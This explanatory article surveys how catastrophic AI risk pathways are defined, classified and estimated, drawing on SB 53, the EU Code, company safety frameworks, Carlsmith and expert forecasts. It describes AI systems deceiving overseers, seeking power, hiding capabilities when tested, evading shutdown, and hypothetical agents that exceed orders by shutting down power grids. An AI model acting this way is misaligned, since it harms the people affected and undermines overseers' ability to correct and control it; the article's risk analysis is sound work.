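# Pathways to Catastrophic Harm from AI: How They Are Classified and How Likely They Look

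## What a catastrophic pathway is

A catastrophic pathway is a chain of steps that leads from a source of danger to very large-scale harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers need the idea because people who warn of catastrophe from AI have different chains in mind. Some expect AI to take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Others fear large groups of AI systems acting together, mass automated persuasion, attackers using AI as an expert assistant, a small group seizing power, or a slow loss of human influence without any single disaster. Evidence for one chain may not apply to another, and a safeguard that blocks one may not block the rest.

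The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes some risks from advanced AI as already causing documented harm and others as uncertain but possibly severe. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that writers on human extinction rarely explain how AI would get from its present abilities to a threat of that size.

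### Hazard, event and consequence

The basic terms come from safety engineering, and Chin takes them from international standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is that event's effect on something people want to protect. A pathway links the hazard, the event and the consequence.

Suppose a factory keeps a tank of chlorine beside a town. The chlorine is the hazard, and it may sit there for thirty years without hurting anyone. One night a corroded valve fails and the gas escapes, which is the event. The wind carries the gas over the nearest houses and forty people die, which is the consequence. There were smaller steps between the tank and the deaths: nobody noticed the corrosion, someone had switched off the alarm, and the town had no evacuation plan. A change at any of these points might have saved lives.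 If the owner had also cut the inspection budget, that cut was a risk factor, because it made the leak more likely without directly harming anyone.

Chin builds AI pathways in the same way. In the biological case, the hazard is a model with the relevant scientific abilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the model's ability as the hazard, like the chlorine, because it is dual-use, meaning that knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps medical research. The scheme fits sudden disasters best. In Chin's pathway for a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is the displacement of human labour, which could take decades, and the consequence is a loss of human autonomy.

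Bengio and colleagues define a hazard in their glossary as any event or activity that could cause harm, which merges two of Chin's categories. Keeping those categories separate is useful because researchers can measure what a model can do long before anything has gone wrong. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a pathway can be clear and still carry very little risk.

### Models, agents and two ways to go wrong

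A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write, program, and answer questions across many fields. A law needs a more precise definition. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) as the first American statute on frontier AI safety. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including those in later rounds of training. Computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and a state agency must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

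An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps and tools with little human direction. It might plan a piece of work, run programs, check the results and carry on without asking, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by their ability to directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. An agent can therefore move a pathway from hazard to event without a person performing the step in between.

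A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers often run one before release to look for dangerous abilities. One type, the uplift study, compares people who have the model with people who have only a baseline such as the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. Developers may tie safeguards to evaluation results by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise stronger protection. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, some models distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

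Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Either could cause a blackout. If saboteurs used a model to bring down a city's grid, the case is misuse, because the model did what its users wanted. If a utility told an agent to cut costs and the agent cut off half the city to lower the bill, the case is misalignment, because nobody wanted the blackout. Screening customers for saboteurs would not prevent the second blackout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that misalignment does not require a hostile or conscious machine and that a badly specified objective is enough. Some failures fit neither category, and researchers have produced competing taxonomies to cover them.

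Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop important AI systems. Misalignment makes loss of control more dangerous, but a system can be misaligned while its operators are still able to switch it off and fix it.

### How large is "catastrophic"?

Writers on AI use the word "catastrophic" for harms that differ in size by a factor of many thousands.

SB 53 sets the lowest bar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of these things:

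- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes some harms, including those from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The threshold of 50 people was a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

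Academic thresholds are far higher. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. Chin refers to several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population affected, with humanity able to recover eventually. This is looser than a threshold based on deaths. The paper's own example, the 1918 influenza, killed 50 to 100 million people and would fall short of a tenth if only deaths counted.

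Existential definitions classify a catastrophe by its effect on the future rather than by the number of deaths. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). Under Bostrom's definition, harm short of extinction must be permanent to count. He wrote in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, that a world war fought with conventional weapons would be extremely horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

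In a hypothetical cyberattack, an unsupervised AI agent disables the computers of several hospitals, and 60 patients die. The table compares this case with two others. In one, someone uses a frontier model's expert help to make a pathogen that kills 20 million people before it dies out. In the other, decision-making passes slowly and permanently to AI, which kills nobody.

| Definition | Hospital attack, 60 deaths | Pathogen, 20 million deaths | Permanent transfer of decisions, no deaths |
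|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Not covered: no single incident |
| Chin | No | Catastrophic | Arguably, as disruption of the global order |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, as Baum reports them | No | Catastrophic | No, unless the economic damage is vast |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | No | Only if it affects about 800 million people | Existential, which is a separate class |
| Bostrom and Ord | No | No, if humanity recovers | Existential, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |

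Of the definitions in the table, only California's counts the hospital attack as a catastrophe. An outcome can also be existential without meeting the lower thresholds. The slow transfer of power, for example, would fall completely outside a law built around single incidents. This is not a serious flaw in SB 53, which is meant to make developers assess and report dangers that a regulator can recognise. But a legal finding of "catastrophic risk" may have almost nothing in common with a philosopher's warning of existential catastrophe.

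### Three endpoints

Existential catastrophe covers several outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment.

Extinction, in the strict biological sense, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions would not qualify if anyone survived. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so on his definition the replacement of our species by worthy successors need not be a catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, takes a similar view and extends it to AI successors, provided they have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make human beings matter morally. Readers who think human survival matters in itself will reject this view and regard some futures that Bostrom and Greaves might welcome as extinction.

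Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries is still reversible if societies eventually recover, even if they don't restore today's states or technologies. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord gave an example of irreversible collapse, a catastrophe that damages the environment so badly that humans remain foragers for ever.

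Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way of getting it back. This may happen without a disaster, even while people are numerous, healthy and well-off. Handing tasks to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can challenge the results, change the objectives or take the work back.

Ord's own third category, in *The precipice* (2020), is a little different. It is an "unrecoverable dystopia", a civilisation that survives but stays locked into a terrible form, such as a totalitarian regime that could never fall. The regime's rulers would be human and would have plenty of influence, so whether humanity as a whole has lost power depends on whose influence one counts. Sienicki and Sienicki leave that question open. It matters a good deal for AI, because a dictator who commands obedient machines is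 a different danger from machines that obey nobody.

### Why severe harm is not yet an endpoint

A large disaster is evidence about the early part of a pathway. If an AI agent caused the 60 hospital deaths, they would show that agents can carry out a lethal attack, and estimates of how likely larger attacks are should rise. But the case for any of the three endpoints depends mainly on later steps, and the deaths would be little evidence about those.

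A pathway to extinction is incomplete unless it explains how the survivors die. People live in scattered places, and some depend much less than others on power grids and global trade. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He held that the difference between them is far greater than the difference between the 99% war and peace, because only total extinction ends all of later history. At today's population, a 99% war would leave some 80 million people, about as many as live in Germany, and a mechanism that explains the first 99% of deaths may not explain the rest. The disasters of the last century killed a far smaller share of humanity. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza scarcely show on a graph of world population.

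Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, perhaps following a thermonuclear war, so he places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a collapse would be irreversible. Anyone making that claim has to explain what the survivors would lack and why they could never get it, because the scale of the destruction alone doesn't show that rebuilding would fail.

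Permanence is hardest to establish for disempowerment. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world with the help of AI and looks very likely to last. Shortly afterwards, an observer still could not be certain that the takeover was permanent, since the regime might fall. The same doubt applies to a slow transfer of decisions to machines. Disempowerment may also arrive without any disaster so, unlike with the other endpoints, many years without one offer little reassurance.

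Nobody can settle these questions by waiting for a catastrophe. Ord points out in the interview with Fitch that people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe leaves no one to learn from the error. The evidence therefore has to concern the separate steps of a pathway, including the late ones that no one has observed.

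## How AI risks are sorted into types

Researchers, regulators and companies group AI risks into types because nobody can prepare separately for every chain of events that might end in catastrophe. They disagree on the types, partly because they use them for different purposes. A scheme that helps an engineer choose a defence may be of little use to a regulator who needs a list of duties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit neatly into one category.

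### By source

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for general readers, describes four sources of danger. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause widespread harm, as when terrorists use it to help make a pathogen or a government uses it for censorship and surveillance. An AI race is competition that pushes companies or armed forces to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control to them, even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from complicated technology and a weak safety culture, as at Chernobyl. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control, for example because the systems pursue flawed objectives, seek power or deceive their overseers.

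Hendrycks and colleagues also propose different remedies for each type of risk. They recommend restricted access and legal liability against malicious use, regulation and international coordination against an AI race, and audits and layered defences against accidents. They think rogue AI needs a larger share of technical research than the other three.

A single disaster can come from several of these sources. In one of their examples, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone malicious obtains it. Reducing the competition, improving the company's security or stopping the malicious user might each have prevented the harm, so the scheme is most useful as a list of places to intervene.

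*The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts AI risks by three causes: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of economies and political systems. It lists races and accidents separately as "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely and more severe. For races, this seems better than treating them as a separate type of risk, because competition does no catastrophic harm until someone deploys something dangerous. Races are therefore a risk factor, but they may still be the best thing for a government to work on.

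### By cause

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They wanted to group pathways that similar safeguards could block. Subject areas such as biology or computer security were little help with that, so they looked mainly at who, if anyone, intends the harm:

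- **Misuse:** a user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give answers that survive human checking although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
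- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person or one system would have prevented it.

Google DeepMind tries to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from hostile users through security, monitoring and restricted access. It addresses misalignment by trying to train the model well and, in case training fails, by watching the model's access and actions as it would an untrusted employee's. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the plan because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, already make severe accidents rare. They also leave out structural risks, which often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

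The line between misalignment and a mistake depends on what an AI system "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly, to cover an instinctive bias and even a model whose training has taught it that a harmful action is good. The utility's agent from the previous section, for example, blacked out half a city to cut costs. This was misalignment if the agent had the information that its operators wanted the lights on, and a mistake if it had no information that the lines fed people's homes. An investigator might struggle to tell which it was, and each would need a different repair.

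Another reason to keep causes apart is that a safeguard against one can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. But they argue that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

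### By attributes

Chin describes each risk by seven properties, which he calls dimensions, and attaches safeguards to the values of each.

| Dimension | What it describes | Values | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm | Intentional or unintentional | Customer identity checks; analysis of past failures |
| Competency | Whether a model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent or incompetent | Capability evaluations; more trustworthy AI |
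| Entity | Who acts | Humans, AI or both | Capability evaluations; better visibility into what agents do |
| Polarity | Whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting | Single-agent or multi-agent | Maps of how agents interact |
| Linearity | Whether causes run in a direct chain or through feedback and cascades | Linear or non-linear | Traditional risk management; analysis of whole systems |
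| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to outsiders | Internalised or externalised | Impact assessments |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order, or second-order and beyond | Evaluation under real-world conditions |

Order is the least familiar of the seven. If automation causes mass unemployment, the lost jobs are a first-order effect, and a political breakdown that follows is a second-order effect.

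The values in the table allow 192 combinations, and Chin works out profiles for six risks. The method is useful because it shows similarities between risks that seem unrelated. For example, Chin scores both a gradual loss of control and a war brought on by an AI race as non-linear, so testing one model in isolation would reveal little about either.

Risks with similar profiles can also need very different safeguards. Chin's profile for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons matches his profile for cyberattacks on every dimension except entity, because AI could in theory carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Yet public health officials would take almost entirely different steps to stop a CBRN attack than network engineers would take to stop a cyberattack. Chin relies on step-by-step pathways, which he models separately, to identify the safeguards specific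 to each risk.

He accepts that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Some of the scores are also questionable. He marks CBRN harm as internalised, though a pandemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. For gradual loss of control, he describes competency as variable in the text but lists it as competent in the summary table.

### By legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues explain how providers can do this in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the Code as voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

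That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. The first is CBRN risk, which covers help with attacks or accidents, especially help that makes them much easier or much more damaging. The second is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

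The list is untidy as a classification because CBRN and cyber offence are subject areas, loss of control is a state of affairs, and manipulation is a method. This inconsistency is not a problem for a regulator, who needs a minimum set of risks that no company can claim to have overlooked. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, and the examples they have to consider include major accidents and concentration of power. For each risk they identify, they must write scenarios and model the pathways that could lead to it. The analysis could include a slow loss of human influence as one of these other risks, but only if the company decides that its model creates such a risk.

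### By what companies test for

AI companies set out their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. By "catastrophic" it means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds cover:

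- AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- AI that could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind;
- AI that people rely on heavily in sensitive settings, and that could plausibly commit sabotage there;
- AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a threshold that Anthropic judged in November 2026 it had met on the basis of expected progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

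Whether a system crosses the sabotage threshold depends on both what it can do and where people use it. A model that is below the threshold in a school might cross it inside an AI company, where it could interfere with the training of its successors.

OpenAI classifies AI risks in two ways. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The "high" threshold for self-improvement, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. This second framework combines the EU's four categories with the thresholds for deaths and damage in California's SB 53, and it places self-improvement under loss of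 control instead of in its own category.

The lists also change. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion and model autonomy, but neither is a tracked category now. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's 2025 revision added research categories for models that might hide their capabilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. Harmful manipulation has returned through the legal framework, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

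Thresholds connect a measurement to a decision, which the academic schemes don't do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. The drawback is that companies choose risks they can test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment might well be severe and impossible to remedy, but no test of a single model could measure it, so its absence from OpenAI's tracked categories isn't evidence that it is unlikely.

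### The named pathways are different kinds of thing

Self-improvement, agent swarms, persuasion, attacks and loss of influence are different kinds of things, but public arguments about AI often present them as rival predictions.

Recursive self-improvement is mainly a risk factor. A model that improves its successor does not directly harm anyone, but it can bring other dangers closer. One reason Anthropic gives for its research threshold is that automated AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Self-improvement can also be a step in a particular pathway. In Chin's sudden loss-of-control pathway, an AI first becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, perhaps by improving itself.

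A swarm is a way of organising agents. The same thousand agents could run an influence campaign, attack a computer network or do medical research. Samwald and colleagues list collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, along with others such as weak human oversight. They do not name swarms as one of the four risks.

Persuasion is a means of causing harm that either people or AI systems can use. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss propaganda under malicious use, but they also describe rogue AIs manipulating politics to gain power. The Code includes persuasion at two levels, listing the ability to persuade as a source of risk and harmful manipulation as one of the four risks.

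Biological and cyber attacks are events, usually ones in which people misuse AI. Seizure of power and gradual disempowerment are closer to outcomes. The damage comes at a decisive moment in a seizure of power and builds up over time in gradual disempowerment.

These differences matter when estimating probabilities. Suppose a company automates its research, and its leaders use the resulting model to run thousands of agents that flood a country with propaganda until those leaders can seize power. A forecaster who gave separate probabilities to self-improvement, swarms, persuasion and seizure of power, and then added them up, would count this one catastrophe four times.

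### A hard case

In a hypothetical border crisis between two states, one state's army orders AI agents to disrupt the other's military communications for a night. The agents run on a commercial model that its developer has licensed for military use. They find that the communications network depends on the civilian power grid, and they shut down the grid as well, without orders. Hospitals lose power and 3,000 people die. The other state's automated defences retaliate before either government has met, and a war begins.

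| Scheme | Where the case falls | Safeguards that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race and rogue AI; organisational risk too, if the army cut corners on safety | International agreements, a shared off-switch, independent audits |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the agents knew; the war is arguably structural | Monitoring and access control, or better testing; new norms between states |
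| Chin | Mixed intent, competent, humans and AI together, multi-agent, non-linear, externalised; first-order deaths and a second-order war | Rules for human–AI teams, maps of agent interactions, analysis of whole systems |
| EU Code and OpenAI's legal framework | Cyber offence and loss of control | Tests and safeguards by the developer, before and after release |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in a high-stakes setting, if the sabotage makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the model is not prone to sabotage |

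The schemes differ first on how to classify the army's order. In ordinary language, someone who uses AI to attack a network is misusing it. Shah and colleagues count a use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, and here the developer licensed the model for war. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss military AI mainly under the AI race. The classification matters in practice because the standard defence against misuse is to keep dangerous users out, which would not stop an army that is an approved customer.

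The blackout is harder to classify. If the agents had rules protecting hospitals and broke them, the developer should look at training and monitoring. If nobody had given them the information that hospitals shared the grid, the army should have tested them in more realistic conditions. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues advise applying safeguards from every area involved, which seems sensible here because it may never be clear what information the agents had.

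Taken literally, the test for a structural risk excludes the war, because better behavior by one group of agents would have prevented it. That seems too strict. Better agents would have removed one trigger, but the two armed forces would still have the automated retaliation that made it so dangerous, and they are likely to meet another trigger sooner or later. Chin remarks that almost any event could set off geopolitical risk.

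The Code and Anthropic's sabotage threshold also assign responsibility differently. The Code places duties only on the developer, so the army and its officers would have none. Anthropic's threshold applies mostly to AI inside AI companies for now, though Anthropic expects it may later extend to systems inside governments.

### Overlaps and gaps

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal the files that contain the model, which would be both misuse and misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a case in which misuse causes misalignment, because someone deliberately corrupts a model's training.

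Exclusive categories are possible if they depend on a single, precise question, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They work less well for whole classes of risk. Chin had to write "variable" in 9 of the 42 entries in his summary table, even with only two or three values for each dimension, because a class such as cyberattacks may be the work of humans or of AI. Even a single event can have mixed intent. In the hard case, the officers meant to attack but did not mean to black out hospitals.

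Classifying each step of a case separately removes much of the difficulty. In the hard case, people deliberately gave the order, the agents extended the attack, and two automated systems escalated it into a war. Each step has a fairly clear type and its own safeguard. Anyone who counts incidents or adds probabilities still needs a rule for assigning each whole case to one category. Overlap does little harm when choosing safeguards, because the worst result is usually a second layer of protection.

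A gap between categories is more serious, because a pathway that fits no category may get no protection. Google DeepMind's four areas have a large gap. Their definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on the developer's intent, so if the head of an AI company used an obedient model to seize power, that would count as neither. It would not be a mistake either, and it would not be structural, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Anthropic's policy addresses this danger by recommending that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with their models.

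## How to judge whether a pathway is plausible

Judging whether a pathway is plausible means asking whether each step can happen, how likely the whole chain is, and when it could happen. These answers can differ widely for the same pathway. Astronomers understand every step by which a large asteroid could end civilisation, yet the chance of it in any one century is tiny. A probability also means little without a date. A 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by 2100 is about 0.14% a year, and governments would have far more time to prepare.

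### What each kind of evidence can show

Real incidents are generally the strongest evidence about whether a step can happen, followed by controlled trials, laboratory tests and then arguments. Trends mainly help in judging when it could happen.

Someone might argue that AI will help amateurs make a biological weapon because models can explain difficult science in plain language, so an amateur should need less training. Arguments show what would have to be true for a pathway to lead to harm, and they are the only evidence anyone has for the last steps of most pathways. But their conclusions depend on their assumptions. A common argument about misalignment holds that a capable AI system would tend to seek resources and continued operation because these help with almost any objective. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but point out that it depends on the system and its constraints,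 so not every capable AI must seek power.

A laboratory test puts a real model in an artificial setting. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical abilities that could be misused. This is good evidence that the ability exists, but much weaker evidence of what an amateur could do with a model's help, because written answers leave out the practical work. Tests of behaviour can understate the danger if a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, or overstate it if the scenario is so contrived that the bad behaviour would never arise elsewhere.

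A controlled trial, such as an uplift study that assigns people to groups at random, gives the best evidence about cause because the groups differ only in whether they have the model. But researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they study harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The results also go out of date quickly, since a trial of last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's.

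A trend in measurements over time can show how fast an ability is growing, but not how much of that ability a catastrophe would require. The rate of growth may also change.

A real incident shows that a step can happen, at least under the conditions at the time. But incidents usually lack a comparison group, so investigators may not be able to tell whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI. Incidents also tend to involve only the early steps of a pathway.

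The absence of incidents is evidence too. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk. Such limits are looser than they sound, because even a disaster with a 26% chance of happening each year has about a one in twenty chance of not happening in a decade. A decade without incidents while models were weak is also a poor guide to the risk once models are stronger.

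### Barriers

Whether a pathway is plausible also depends on whether people could stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore examine the barriers along each chain as well as its steps. For a misaligned AI system, they list six things that would have to fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. More simply, a chain leads to permanent catastrophe only if detection, intervention and recovery all fail.

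The short version is a useful checklist, but it can lead to miscalculations. Suppose an AI agent starts to corrupt the software behind a country's power grid. The operators have an 80% chance of noticing in time. If they notice, they have a 70% chance of stopping it. If they don't stop it, the country has a 95% chance of eventually recovering. Multiplying the three failure rates (20%, 30% and 5%) gives 0.3%, which is too low.

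That answer is wrong because noticing a problem does not stop it. The operators interrupt the chain only if they notice the problem and then succeed in stopping it, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. The chain continues in the other 44% of cases, and the country never recovers in 5% of those. That is 2.2% of all cases, about seven times the first answer.

Engineers draw this kind of calculation as an event tree, which starts from an event and branches forward through its possible consequences. A fault tree works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both are standard in other dangerous industries.

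Barriers can also share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. In the example, the engineers who would rebuild the grid need telephones, fuel and food, all of which depend on electricity. The 95% estimate may therefore be fair for an ordinary blackout but far too high for this one.

Recovery has received more attention recently. The first Singapore Consensus (2025) covered risk assessment, safer development and control after release. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into this scheme because, to detect it, people would have to notice that they were losing the ability to take back decisions while they still had some of it.

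### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a whole chain of premises is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made public in 2021. It covers the period to 2070 and a single pathway, in which misaligned AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

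| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and models its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
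| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The overall probability is very sensitive to small disagreements. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Two people could therefore find each other's judgements reasonable at every step and still reach final estimates that differ almost sevenfold.

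The layout also makes the estimate easy to update. A reader who now regards the first two premises as settled can set them to 100%, and the other four then give about 10%. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and whether people could contain the damage. Even an accurate estimate would cover only this pathway and leave out others, such as a dictator using obedient AI.

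### When steps depend on one another

Carlsmith could multiply his probabilities because each one assumed that the earlier premises were true. People often multiply probabilities that don't make this assumption. If six steps each have a 50% chance when considered alone, and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But if each step after the first has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%. This is ten times larger, even though each step considered alone can still have a 50% chance.

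The steps in a pathway are often connected. Releasing a model that should have been held back suggests that a company's managers are careless or in a hurry, and such managers are also more likely to ignore the first warnings. One can make almost any event look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy."

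Dependence between steps can also lower the chain's overall probability. If an early disaster frightened governments into strict controls, each later step might have only a 30% chance once the earlier ones had happened, and the same chain would have a probability of about 0.1%. Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about which of these effects is stronger. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the dependence between steps among the main obstacles to measuring the risk.

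Separate pathways may share a cause that makes them more likely to happen together. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a reckless AI race. In a race, a catastrophic attack and a catastrophic loss of control each have a 50% chance, and neither affects the chance of the other. Without a race, neither happens. Each catastrophe then has an overall chance of 10%. If the two were independent overall, the chance of both would be 1%, but with the shared cause it is 5% (20% × 50% × 50%).

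The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 19% to 15% because the catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures. This is little reassurance, since a country dealing with one catastrophe is poorly equipped to handle another. However, preventing the race would prevent both catastrophes.

### What experts estimate

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute says the panel has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions) and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario,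 AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. So most experts expect AI to do serious harm, but few expect it to kill a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters explained the gap by saying that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one came.

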